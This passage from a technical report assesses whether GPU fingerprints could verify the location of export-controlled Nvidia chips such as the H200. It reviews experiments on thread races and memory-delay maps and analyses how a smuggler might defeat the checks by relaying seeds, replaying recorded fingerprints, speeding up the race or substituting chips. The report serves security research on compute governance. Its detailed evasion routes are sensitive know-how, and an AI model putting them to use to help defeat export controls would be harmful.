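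The fingerprints were much less stable than a cryptographic key. The program identified a group of ten computers with 93% accuracy, but this fell to 50.3% after a reboot. Some devices kept the same fingerprint after every reboot, while others produced a new one each time. Accuracy also fell from around 90% to around 60% when a program trained on version 80 of the Chrome browser was used with version 81. The laboratory tests covered only temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C and did not control the GPU's voltage.

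Laor and colleagues also collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In one test on this data, the program had ten sets of readings from each device and identified the right device 9.22% of the time, compared with 0.05% for guessing. That is too unreliable for an export authority to accuse anyone, but it could still help advertisers, who combine many clues about a visitor. Adding DrawnApart to an existing tracking method raised the median time it could follow a browser from 17.5 to 28 days.

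Even the 95.8% result does not answer the authority's question. The program had to choose one of ten known computers, so it would have picked one of them even if shown an eleventh. An owner who substitutes another H200 presents such an unknown device. To detect it, the authority needs a threshold for rejecting unknown devices and a measured false acceptance rate.

Later methods relied on races between threads instead of drawing times. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) used WebGPU, a newer way for websites to run general calculations on a GPU. On computers with a GTX 1650 GPU, it made 256 threads compete for a lock and used the order in which they got it as the fingerprint. In preliminary tests on six of these computers and four phones, the method was up to 310 times faster than DrawnApart and up to 1.8 times as accurate.

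In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (2025), Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz identified devices from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy by recording the order in which threads increased a shared counter. Accuracy stayed stable across more than 2 million fingerprints taken under various conditions. Tee and Happel adapted this approach to H200s in 2026.

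The web studies mostly tested whether a site could recognise visitors who did nothing to prevent it. A visitor trying to avoid recognition would want to look like a different visitor or be indistinguishable from the rest. A smuggler has the harder task of making another machine look like one particular H200, but also has far more control, and can replace the driver, rewrite the test program and experiment on the chip for months.

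In an expanded version of *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026), the opponent is a thief who has stolen a visitor's password and ordinary browser details. To stop the thief from replaying an old response, a website could vary the calculation in each challenge. If a challenge can contain up to *L* commands from a set of *M*, the number of possible challenges is

*C* = *M* + *M*² + … + *M*ᴸ

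With *L* = 5 and *M* = 10, there are 111,110 challenges, and recording the answers at one per second would take about 31 hours. A thief who has the victim's attention for a minute could not easily do this, but the owner of an H200 could do it over a weekend. Allowing ten commands instead of five would extend the recording time to about 350 years, but the answers might still be predictable because those to different challenges may be closely related. Laor and colleagues leave testing different challenges to future work.

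### Why "unclonable" is a goal

Research on the arbiter PUF, a simple design, shows that a huge number of possible challenges can give a false sense of security. Two electrical signals race through a chain of *n* stages, and each bit of the challenge determines whether they swap paths at one stage. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 if one signal arrives first and 0 if the other does. A chain of 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, far too many to record.

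But the delays at each stage simply add up. The difference between the arrival times is

Δ(*c*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁φ₁(*c*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*c*)

Each φ is +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate it from the challenge. The weights *w* describe the delays in one chip. An attacker therefore needs to estimate only 65 numbers to predict the responses to all 2⁶⁴ challenges. *Physical Unclonable Function-based Key Sharing for IoT Security* (2018) reports that a machine-learning model trained on 1,000 challenges and responses predicted an arbiter PUF's other responses with up to 99% accuracy. The circuit could still be stable and unique, but its responses were predictable, so a software model could answer in its place.

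The paper's own design avoids the problem by using its PUF only to generate a key inside the chip. After enrolment, the designers destroy the fuses that gave access to the responses, so an attacker has no responses to learn from. A fingerprint check cannot use this defence because the verifier has to see the responses, and the owner can collect any number of them.

Designers have also made the circuits more complex. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) cites attacks going back to 2010 and newer designs meant to resist them, such as the "interpose PUF" of 2018. A better learning method may later break a design that resists current attacks, and a chip's fingerprint has to last for the chip's working life.

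Attackers have also copied PUFs physically. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues used a focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished circuits, to make one chip's SRAM start up with the same pattern as another's (*Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, 2013, cited in *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, 2023).

Neither result shows that anyone can copy an H200's fingerprint. A race among a GPU's multiprocessors depends on caches, schedulers and memory traffic, and no known simple sum describes it the way one describes the arbiter PUF. Even Nvidia probably couldn't make a second H200 with the same timing. A software model seems a more realistic threat, particularly if much of the fingerprint comes from which blocks are switched off. An attacker might then work out that pattern once and simulate its effects. Tee and Happel expect that ruling out such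 models would take repeated rounds of attack and redesign, helped by inside knowledge of how GPUs work.

They also suggest developing many fingerprint functions and keeping some secret, so that an owner who had modelled the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check. The authority would have to run the secret functions on every chip before sale and store the results, because it would have no trustworthy record for checking the results of any function invented later.

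## Experiments on GPU fingerprints

In May and June 2026, researchers published two sets of fingerprint measurements on recent Nvidia GPUs. Tee and Happel wanted a location check that would still work after an owner had extracted a chip's key, and tested their method on 24 H200s. Alpay and Alpay wanted to let cloud customers check a rented GPU without relying on Nvidia's keys, and measured how long each part of a GPU waits for data from memory. Both papers report accuracy of up to 100%, but only the H200 test compared chips of the same model.

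### A race to a shared counter

A GPU can add one to a number in its memory in a single indivisible step, called an atomic operation. When many multiprocessors try to do this to the same number at once, the hardware has to serve them one after another. Each receives the value it found, which shows its place in the queue. The order depends on tiny differences in timing, so it varies between chips. Hohentanner and colleagues had used such a race to recognise devices through a web browser, and Tee and Happel refined it:

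1. The program warms up the GPU.
2. In each round, a seed determines which thread takes part in each multiprocessor and how long that thread waits.
3. The thread adds one to the counter and records the value it found there.
4. At regular intervals, all the multiprocessors wait for one another before the race continues.
5. After the last round, the program joins all the recorded values into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

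The threads and delays change from round to round, so one run records many slightly different races.

To compare two fingerprints *x* and *y*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between corresponding values:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|

This suits a race better than counting mismatches, because a multiprocessor that finishes one place later than before adds only 1 to the distance. The method needs no machine learning, so anyone can see why two fingerprints did or did not match.

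It is harder to say why two chips differ. Nvidia doesn't publish enough about its hardware to predict the order of the queue, so Tee and Happel improved the program by trial and error. They don't say whether they tuned it on the same GPUs they later tested. If they did, their reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

### Results on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel rented the H200s through vast.ai, a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 GPUs, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks, then combined the results over the possible splits. A check succeeded if the closest enrolled fingerprint came from the same GPU.

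| Method of checking | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. The second run helps because the errors seem to come from occasional bad runs. Fingerprints from one GPU were usually close together, but occasionally one was far from the rest.

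This is good evidence that software can tell H200s apart, at least over a short period, but the confidence intervals make it look stronger than it is. They roughly match the standard formula's result for six errors in 480 independent runs and no errors in 240 independent pairs, but the experiment measured only 24 chips, 20 times each. The intervals therefore describe how reliably the method would recognise these 24 GPUs again under the same conditions. Another 24 H200s might include two that are much more alike.

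The data set is about 23 minutes of GPU time. The paper does not report how far apart the runs were. Ten runs in a row would take half a minute, which leaves little time for the chip to change. The paper also does not report how many servers the GPUs came from, and GPUs in different servers can differ in cooling, power supply and driver as well as silicon. Exchanging GPUs between servers, in a swap like DrawnApart's, would separate these causes, but nobody seems to have published such a test with H200s.

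In a separate test, Tee and Happel collected fingerprints from 8 GPUs with 16 seeds each. Fingerprints made with different seeds were clearly farther apart than those made with the same seed. An owner therefore cannot pass a new challenge by resending an old answer. But the seed sets the same delays on every H200, so some of the difference between seeds must be common to all H200s, and an owner could learn that part from any other H200. The experiment did not measure how much of the remaining, chip-specific part an owner could predict from earlier answers.

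The running time is also a problem for a location check. Each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 km to the possible distance in ordinary fibre, so a 1% variation in a 2.9-second run would add 2,900 km, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent running time would hide a move, but they give only the approximate average. A shorter race may be possible. In 2022, Laor and colleagues built a prototype in which threads raced for a lock, and it identified near-identical desktop computers with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds.

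### Maps of memory delay

Alpay and Alpay measured a different effect, which arises because some of a GPU's multiprocessors have a longer path to memory than others through the chip's internal network. Their program makes each multiprocessor read from each region of memory and counts the clock cycles it waits. Each read depends on the result of the one before, so the GPU cannot hide the delay by doing several reads at once. The measurements form a table with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each region.

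Ordinary programs hide these delays by making thousands of requests at once. On an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for workstations, Alpay and Alpay found an effective time of 11.6 nanoseconds per 128-byte piece of data with 8 groups of threads, but only 0.08 nanoseconds with about 3,000 groups. The differences between multiprocessors are easiest to see when there is little traffic, so the fingerprint program has to read slowly deliberately.

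The table was very stable. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, at full load for six hours, and the median jitter over time was 0.09 cycles. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, found delays from 288 to 420 cycles across one RTX 5090, a range more than a thousand times the jitter.

Alpay and Alpay also trained a program to tell two Blackwell chips apart using only the shape of their tables, ignoring overall speed. It was right every time, but the chips were different models: an RTX 5090 with 170 active multiprocessors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Anyone who knew the two products could have told them apart by counting the rows. The result does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this limitation and leave the same-model question to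 earlier work on fingerprinting.

### Two L40s

Alpay and Başaran made the missing comparison, also in June 2026, on the L40, a data-centre GPU from the Ada generation, which Nvidia launched around the same time as Hopper. They measured the delay from each of its 142 multiprocessors to 256 addresses in the L2 cache, the large fast memory that all the multiprocessors share. The multiprocessors took measurements one at a time so that they would not slow one another down. The delays on one L40 ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, and repeated measurements typically varied by only 0.006 cycles.

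Alpay and Başaran then measured a second L40. Its average delay was 277.8 cycles, against 277.5 for the first, so a simple speed test could not have separated them. But the pattern of delays across the multiprocessors was clearly different, with a correlation of only 0.63. Multiprocessors with the same number on the two chips typically differed by about 12 cycles, and at most by almost 38. A program trained on the patterns identified the right chip every time, even after the difference in average speed was removed.

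The evidence is strong for these two chips but limited for L40s in general, as Alpay and Başaran acknowledge, because two chips cannot show how often a third would resemble one of them. The L40s were also in different machines with different drivers. A driver seems unlikely to produce such a detailed pattern, but changing the driver on one chip and measuring again would have shown whether it did.

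The likely cause also affects how well the method would scale. Alpay and Başaran attribute the difference mainly to manufacturing variation combined with the pattern of disabled multiprocessors. The L40 has two of its 144 multiprocessors disabled, which allows only 10,296 patterns. If the pattern produced most of the fingerprint, a fleet of 100,000 L40s would contain about ten chips with each pattern, even if every pattern were equally common. The H100 has 12 of 144 disabled, which allows roughly 10¹⁷ patterns in principle, though Nvidia's rules for using faulty chips presumably permit far fewer.

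A map of this kind would be easy for a hostile owner to copy. Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula describes most of it:

*L*(*s*, *m*) ≈ μ + *a*(*s*) + *b*(*m*)

Here *L* is the delay between multiprocessor *s* and cache address *m*, μ is the chip's average delay, *a* depends only on the multiprocessor, and *b* depends only on the address. The formula accounts for 87% of the variation. Adding one more term, a number for each multiprocessor multiplied by a number for each address, raises this to 98%. About 800 numbers can therefore replace a table of 36,352. An owner could also store the whole table, because it doesn't change between checks.

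The program measures the delays on the owner's machine and reports the results, so the owner could alter it to report any table without physically imitating the delays. Alpay and Alpay's certificate includes hashes of the code and an archive of the raw data, which let a verifier check that the evidence is consistent, but not that a real GPU produced it. They recommend the method for cooperative hosts and say that manufacturer attestation is stronger where it is available. A cloud customer could still use their method to discover that an honest but careless provider had moved a job to another GPU.

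### Signatures shared by a whole model

Some of the structure in a delay map comes from the chip's design and is the same on every chip of a model. Alpay and Alpay used it to recognise three types of data-centre GPU:

| GPU | Generation | Structure found |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta, 2017 | One memory region, with no visible division |
| H200 | Hopper | L2 cache in two parts, with a penalty of about 31 cycles for using the far part |
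| B200 | Blackwell | Two pieces of silicon with 74 multiprocessors each, and a penalty of 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds, for crossing between them |

A customer who had paid for an H200 could use this to detect a V100. A weaker chip from the same generation would be harder to detect. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) describes the same two-part cache in the H20, a Hopper GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. To tell an H20 from an H200, the customer would also have to count the multiprocessors or measure their speed.

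The size of a penalty is a less useful signature than the structure, because the size depends heavily on how the program measures it. On the H20, a read took about 276 cycles from the near part of the cache and about 446 from the far part, a gap of 170 cycles instead of 31. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger discrepancy on the B300, a later version of the B200. Reading from main memory attached to the other piece of silicon took an extra 193.4 nanoseconds, about 12 times the B200 figure. Once the data was in the L2 cache, crossing added only about 3 nanoseconds.

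Where the data was stored may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues used a new feature of Nvidia's software to place data on a chosen piece of silicon. They found that ordinary memory requests spread data across both pieces, which could blur the boundary between them in a simpler test. A verifier should therefore compare a chip only with reference measurements made by exactly the same program.

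Wang and colleagues tested eight B300s, and the crossing penalty varied by only 1.9 nanoseconds among them. The penalty is therefore useful for recognising the GPU model, but it would be a poor way to tell the eight chips apart.

Rounding errors can also reveal a GPU's model. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, and different GPU designs round and combine them slightly differently. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes running a fixed calculation, collecting the small deviations in a list *E*, and hashing them to get a short identifier:

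*R* = H(*E*)

Hashing works here because all GPUs of the same model produce identical deviations. It would not work on Tee and Happel's fingerprints, which vary slightly from run to run. The rounding method is designed to accept any GPU of the right model, so it cannot detect when one H200 is swapped for another.

### From 24 chips to 1,000

Recognising one H200 among 24 is much easier than finding it in a national register. The paired runs in Tee and Happel's experiment produced no errors, but the confidence interval allows an error rate of up to 1.5%. Suppose that this pessimistic figure is the true one. Suppose also that every wrong chip in a register has the same probability *p* of looking closer than the right chip, independently of the others. A search through *N* chips then fails with probability

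*E*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹

Setting *E*(24) to 0.015 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.985^(1/23) ≈ 0.00066

That is about one false match in 1,500 comparisons. It sounds small, but a search makes a comparison with every chip in the register:

| Chips in the register | Chance that the search picks the wrong chip |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

The export authority seldom needs such a search. When it challenges the H200 in Malaysia, it already knows which chip it should be testing and compares the response with that chip's record. Under the same assumptions, a randomly chosen wrong chip would pass about once in 1,500 attempts, regardless of the register's size. The authority would need a full search only in cases such as customs officers seizing a GPU that could no longer present its key.

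More seeds would help with both tasks. If false matches with two seeds were independent, a wrong chip would match on both about once in 2.3 million comparisons. Searching 100,000 chips would then fail about 4% of the time instead of almost always. Tee and Happel likewise expect a larger register to need more fingerprints at both enrolment and checking.

### Where the calculation could be wrong

The assumption of independence does most of the work in these figures, and there are reasons to doubt it in both directions.

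The single-run results suggest that errors might come mainly from bad runs. A bad run is so far from every record that the closest match is more or less random. That match will usually be wrong with 24 chips in the register and almost always wrong with 1,000, so enlarging the register barely raises the error rate. If 1.5% of checks among 24 chips failed for this reason, only about 1.6% would fail among 1,000, not 48%. The remedy would be to repeat the check when no record matched well.

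Errors might instead come from pairs of chips that are persistently alike, perhaps because the same multiprocessors are switched off. Repeating the test would then help much less. The 24 H200s form only 276 pairs, so even if none of them was persistently alike, the true proportion of lookalike pairs could be as high as about 1%, and that estimate generously treats the pairs as independent. At that rate, a chip in a register of 1,000 would have about ten lookalikes on average, and the one-in-1,500 figure for checking a claimed identity would be far too optimistic.

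The calculation also equates finding the closest record with accepting or rejecting a claim. In the experiment, as in DrawnApart's laboratory tests, the right chip was always among the candidates. Checking the H200 in Malaysia requires a distance threshold instead. The paper's histograms show that distances within a GPU are generally smaller than distances between GPUs, but Tee and Happel report no threshold and no rates of false acceptance or rejection. Accepting the better of two runs would also give a wrong chip two chances to pass.

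A strict threshold can flag many honest visits. In the expanded DrawnApart study, Laor and colleagues tested whether a website could detect visitors who lied about their type of GPU. To catch 99% of the lies, the site would also have had to flag 80.6% of honest visits, and to catch 99.9%, it would have had to flag 91%. These rates do not apply to a program running directly on an H200, because browser measurements are much noisier. But they show that a method can identify devices far better than chance and still be too unreliable for deciding whom to accuse.

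A smuggler would look for a substitute that matches the enrolled chip rather than pick one at random. Someone with 750 eight-GPU servers could test all 6,000 of their H200s against the enrolled chip. With a false-match probability of 0.00066, about four would pass with a given seed. Nobody has measured whether the same four would pass with the next seed.

### Larger samples

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the counter race on a larger set of H200s. The largest related sample is still DrawnApart's, with 2,550 devices. Its drawing test reached 95.8% accuracy on one set of ten near-identical computers in the laboratory. On the volunteers' devices, Laor and colleagues identified the correct device 23% to 29% of the time when they had many earlier measurements, and 5% to 9% of the time when they had ten or fewer sets of them. Guessing would have been right about 1% of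 the time or less.

Those tests differed in much more than the number of devices. The volunteers restarted their computers, updated their browsers and ran other programs. Most of them also had different hardware from one another, which should have made identification easier. The drop therefore does not predict how H200s would do, but it is a reason not to assume that a laboratory result will hold in a working fleet.

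A much better test would be practical. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pair of GPUs in 100,000 is persistently alike, researchers would need to test about 300,000 pairs without mistaking one GPU for the other, if they again treated pairs as independent. About 775 GPUs, or 97 servers with eight each, would provide that many pairs. At 20 runs per GPU, the measurements would take about a minute on each chip. A large cloud company could run them during maintenance, and Nvidia could run them before shipping the chips.

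### Conditions nobody has tested

An H200 might stay in service for years, so its fingerprint has to remain recognisable through everything that ordinarily happens to a GPU. Tee and Happel list ageing, transport, power cycling and temperature as subjects for further research. Evidence from other chips gives some idea of what to expect:

| Condition | Closest published evidence | What is missing for the H200 |
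|---|---|---|
| Months of use | DrawnApart fingerprints drifted slowly over 130 days | Repeated measurements of the same chips over months or years |
| Temperature and load | An L40's average delays barely moved during an hour at full load and 63 °C | Controlled tests across the temperatures found in data centres |
| Restarts and transport | DrawnApart's accuracy on ten computers fell from 93% to 50.3% after a restart | Measurements before and after switching off and shipping |
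| New drivers | Changing the browser version cut DrawnApart's accuracy from about 90% to 60% | The same chip measured with several drivers |
| A hostile owner | None on a data-centre GPU | An attempt to predict, speed up or imitate the response |

The fingerprints drifted fairly little over 130 days. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, Laor and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.09 between different devices, and later measurements of the same device stayed far above that. But results from web browsers and consumer GPUs are a poor guide to a server that runs near its power limit day and night. Heavier use could wear the transistors faster, while a data centre's steady cooling could make the measurements less noisy.

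For the load test on the L40, Alpay and Başaran used a program they had trained to recognise which multiprocessor had produced a set of delays. It was almost always right when the chip was idle, but its accuracy fell to 8.5% on measurements made under load. Retraining it on such measurements raised its accuracy to 91.4%. The load had hardly changed the averages for each multiprocessor, but it had changed the finer details. The program was locating multiprocessors within one chip, not telling two chips apart, so the test does not show that the L40's identity would be lost under load. It does suggest that an authority should either enrol chips under several loads or require the owner to stop other work during a check.

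Enrolling under several conditions also worked for software updates in the web experiments. When Laor and colleagues trained their program on measurements from several browser versions, its accuracy stayed at about 90% on all ten versions they tried. Nvidia could do the same for new drivers by measuring a sample of chips before each release and working out how their fingerprints changed. It could correct the existing records only if the change were similar on every chip. Otherwise, the authority would have to re-enrol each H200 after the owner already had it, and would need other proof that it was measuring the original chip.

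Confidential mode may also affect the fingerprint, because it changes how the GPU exchanges data with its host. Tee and Happel do not report whether they had it on. The effect might be small, since the race takes place inside the GPU, but an authority that planned to combine a fingerprint with attestation would need to test them together.

The most important untested case is a hostile owner. In the 2026 GPU experiments, the machines ran the fingerprint program as written and returned the true result. No one seems to have given a skilled team an H200, the source code and a few months to try to produce the right answer without the chip. Tee and Happel have published their code and data, so other researchers can start on such an attack.

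## Moved, substituted and transplanted chips: what a fingerprint check would catch

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identified the chip's private key as the main security problem in remote location checks, because an owner who extracts it can fake the chip's location. Tee and Happel therefore propose a check that needs no key. The fingerprint identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away it can be:

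1. Before the sale, the authority draws a set of random seeds and runs the race several times on the chip with each one. It stores the seeds and the responses.
2. Later, a landmark server sends the chip a seed that nobody has used since enrolment, and starts a clock.
3. The chip runs the race with that seed and returns the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and compares the result with the stored responses.
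5. If they match closely enough, the landmark subtracts the time the race should take and converts the rest into a maximum distance, as it would for a signed reply.

The authority cannot calculate an H200's response to a seed, so it can only use seeds it has already tried on that chip. It also cannot send a seed twice, because the owner may have kept the first response. Each chip therefore leaves the factory with a limited supply of usable seeds. Failed checks also use up seeds, so an owner could exhaust the supply by repeatedly claiming that the connection was bad.

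The stored responses also have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could use an ordinary computer to answer every future challenge. An authority could publish its list of public keys, by contrast, without weakening the check.

### The cost of enrolment

In their accuracy test, Tee and Happel enrolled each seed with eight runs of about 2.9 seconds. At that rate, a stock of seeds for five years would take this long to record:

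| Challenges | Seeds for five years | Enrolment time per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 | 23 minutes |
| Weekly | 260 | 1.7 hours |
| Daily | 1,825 | 11.8 hours |
| Hourly | 43,800 | 11.8 days |

Daily challenges would be affordable. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, enrolling a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars would cost about $35. A manufacturer that shipped a million chips a year would need about 1,340 test slots running day and night. Enrolling each chip at several temperatures or under several loads would multiply both the cost and the number of slots.

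Tee and Happel's test got its perfect score by taking the better match of two runs with the same seed. A hostile owner could exploit this by using a computer in Malaysia to forward the seed to the H200 in Shenzhen. The answer would come back late, but the owner could pass off the first run as a bad one and use the saved answer to reply on time in the second. The authority would need a fresh seed for each run, which would double the enrolment time for daily checks to about 24 hours.

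Testing one GPU for three seconds a day can hold up a whole cluster, because GPUs training a large model work in step and all wait when one stops. If the authority challenged 10,000 GPUs in one cluster at separate times, the pauses could total about eight hours a day, so it would have to challenge them all at once.

### How much time an owner could save

The long running time creates a conflict between identifying the chip and locating it. An owner who makes the 2.9-second race run 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of extra distance in ordinary fibre. Tee and Happel say an owner could do this by optimising the program or overclocking the chip. The program also starts by warming up the GPU, a step the owner could presumably skip by keeping the chip warm.

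As with signing, the authority could subtract only the fastest time anyone could achieve. But an honest chip that ran slightly slower, perhaps on a hot day, would then appear much farther away than it is.

The shorter the race, the less there is to save. Singapore is about 300 km from the landmark in Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen about 2,500 km, so an owner would have to save 3 milliseconds to hide a chip in Singapore and 25 to hide one in Shenzhen:

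| Length of the race | Saving that hides a chip in Singapore | Saving that hides a chip in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 150 milliseconds | 2% | 17% |
| 10 milliseconds | 30% | Impossible |

*SAGE*, the timed software attestation for the A100, suggests how precise such a program can be. Its best version took 0.494 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.3 milliseconds above that. Adding one instruction that does nothing to each pass through the main loop was enough to exceed the limit. They got this precision by writing the machine code by hand. It ran about 230% faster than the version from Nvidia's assembler and used 99% of the GPU's peak capacity. The remaining 1% still amounts to 5 milliseconds, which corresponds to 500 km. This version left out one of their planned defences, because including it cut the GPU's use to 75%.

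A race between threads is much harder to make time-optimal than *SAGE*'s code, which leaves no clock cycle idle and so gives an attacker little to trim. Tee and Happel's threads deliberately wait for random periods and then for one another. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) describes a PUF's response time as a delay that nobody can bypass or split among several machines, provided that nobody can clone the PUF. That may be true of a dedicated circuit, but the race on an H200 is a program that the owner can rewrite.

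Distance-bounding protocols for keys time only a trivial exchange. That would not work for a fingerprint, because a computer in Malaysia could answer the exchange while the H200 in Shenzhen ran the race. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) describes a similar trick, called terrorist fraud, in which a dishonest device owner helps a nearby accomplice to make the device seem closer. Some protocols resist it by tying the device's long-term secret to the exchange, so that the owner cannot help without giving the secret away. This would not deter a smuggler who has already extracted the key and owns both machines, because he would only be giving the secret to himself.

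The authority could instead cut the race into short pieces. The landmark would send the seed for a 10-millisecond race and send the next seed only after receiving the answer. If the network took 2 milliseconds, each reply would arrive within 12 milliseconds. Even without subtracting any running time, that would place the chip within 1,200 km and rule out Shenzhen. Running 290 such races would take about 3.5 seconds and provide as much racing time as the original test. This is only a suggestion, and it would fail if the constant stopping and starting obscured the differences between chips. Ivanov and colleagues used races between threads on an A100 as a source of random numbers, and the output passed standard tests of randomness, so a badly designed race can produce almost pure noise.

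### Sending a recorded fingerprint

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a relay can defeat a location check based on network timing alone. They write that their fingerprint "closes that gap" because the nearby machine that answers in the chip's place has a different map of memory delays. But that machine can send a file listing the enrolled chip's delays without having the same delays itself.

An owner could run the fingerprinting program once on the real H200, save the table of delays, and ship the chip elsewhere. At each later check, a small computer in Malaysia would add a little random noise to the saved table and send it again. Because the delays are so stable, the old table would look as good as a new one.

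The hashes in Alpay and Alpay's certificate do not prevent this. The certificate includes

*C* = H(source) ‖ H(configuration) ‖ H(*S*) ‖ H(*R*) ‖ *M*

Here *S* is the summary of the delays, *R* is the archive of raw measurements, and *M* contains the decision rule and a description of the device. Matching hashes show only that the files are unaltered, so a forger can invent *R*, compute *S* from it, and hash both. The formula contains no nonce, so a certificate made from an old recording would also pass. Alpay and Alpay commit to the network evidence with a separate hash that does not cover *S*, so one machine could produce the map and another could answer the landmarks.

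The paper's threat model includes a provider who replays evidence from another machine, but the certificate is suited only to cooperative hosts, for which the paper recommends it.

*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) distinguishes weak PUFs, which have few possible challenges, from strong PUFs, which have many. Engineers usually use weak PUFs to generate keys and strong ones to answer a verifier's challenges. A fixed map of delays resembles a weak PUF whose entire contents go to the verifier. Tee and Happel's race is meant to work like a strong one. A fresh seed stops an owner from resending old answers, but the owner can still forward the seed to the real chip, so the verifier can detect a relay only by timing the reply.

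### Signing the fingerprint in a TEE

Having trusted code inside the GPU run the race and sign the result prevents forged measurements only while the signing key is secret. During that time, the signature shows that genuine firmware reported the fingerprint, but it also identifies the chip, so the fingerprint adds little. An owner who has extracted the key can sign any result he likes.

A signature from the CPU's TEE would be more useful, because the owner would have to defeat a second device. As in *SAGE*, a program in the TEE could time the GPU from inside the same server, then sign a short answer for the landmark. This would separate the slow timing test from the measurement of distance. But it would depend on the CPU's key, and Chuang and colleagues have already extracted such a key.

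The authority could install its own sealed timing device in the data centre. The device would easily detect a relay to Shenzhen, but a cable to a GPU in the next building adds only microseconds, far less than the normal variation in *SAGE*'s running time. The device would therefore show that the enrolled chip was nearby, but not that it was in the right server.

### The five deceptions

The table shows how a timed check would perform against each way of deceiving the authority about the H200 in Malaysia. The fingerprint column assumes a fresh seed.

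| Deception | Key still secret | Key copied | Seeded fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay to a distant chip | The delay exposes it | The owner can answer locally instead | The delay exposes it unless the owner speeds up the race |
| Cloned identity | Impossible | Passes | Fails unless the owner can also model the chip |
| Substitution | Fails | Passes if the new chip signs with the old key | Should fail, unless the two chips are too alike |
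| Transplant on the same site | Passes | Passes | Should pass |
| Relocation to another country | A long delay exposes it | A clone left behind can answer | The delay exposes it unless the owner speeds up the race |

A fingerprint check catches nothing that a key check would miss unless someone has copied the key, as in the second and third rows.

### Checking a chip in trusted hands

A fingerprint check is more reliable when the authority has the chip in front of it, because the owner cannot forward the seed or replace the program. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the authority pick a chip at random from its register and require the owner to send it to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. They warn that an owner might remove a chip's identifier and attach it to another chip, or send a replica. Staff with their own server could run the race and compare the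 result with the record, and would not need to time the reply. A different H200 should fail even if the owner had copied the original's key to it.

Avellar and Grunewald intend the short deadline to confirm that the chip was already in the country, but it may not be short enough. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might be able to bring back a single chip in time, although returning hundreds at once would be much harder. The method also depends on the fingerprint still matching after the chip has travelled and been moved to a different server, which Tee and Happel have not yet tested.

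An inspector who visits the data centre has less control. In the Super Micro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas, and one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Such a replica could not run the race, but a working server could forward the inspector's seed to the real chip unless the inspector first disconnected the server from the network.

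### Moving the package to another board

In a transplant, the key and the fingerprint should both stay with the chip. The package contains the fused key as well as the multiprocessors, caches and memory that determine the fingerprint, so a check should still pass after the move. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have published measurements of a data-centre GPU before and after a transplant. The nearest evidence is DrawnApart's processor swap, in which the fingerprints stayed with the processors.

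A new board could still change the fingerprint, since it powers the chip and affects its cooling. Ivanov and colleagues rejected earlier GPU fingerprints as a source of random numbers partly because they relied on conditions such as supply voltage, which an attacker can control. If the fingerprint did change, the authority would see a mismatch but could not tell whether the cause was a transplant, an honest repair or a substituted chip.

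Technicians already move consumer GPUs between boards:

- Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090* describes a technician who took the processor and memory off a gaming card and soldered them to a new board with room for twice as much memory. He also installed leaked, modified firmware.
- TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* reports on a video of a factory where robotic arms remove the chips from gaming cards and other machines solder them to boards that fit in servers.

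Both reports concern gaming cards, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. On an H200, the memory would move with the package, but the package may be harder to solder. Secure boot should also reject modified firmware. This check would not prevent a transplant between two ordinary H200 boards, which already have suitable firmware.

Evidence about data-centre GPUs is less direct. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair them, mainly H100s and A100s. One handled up to 500 a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another handled up to 200 a month. The work includes repairing circuit boards and replacing broken parts, which takes some of the skills needed to move a chip to a new board, but the article does not mention anyone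 doing that.

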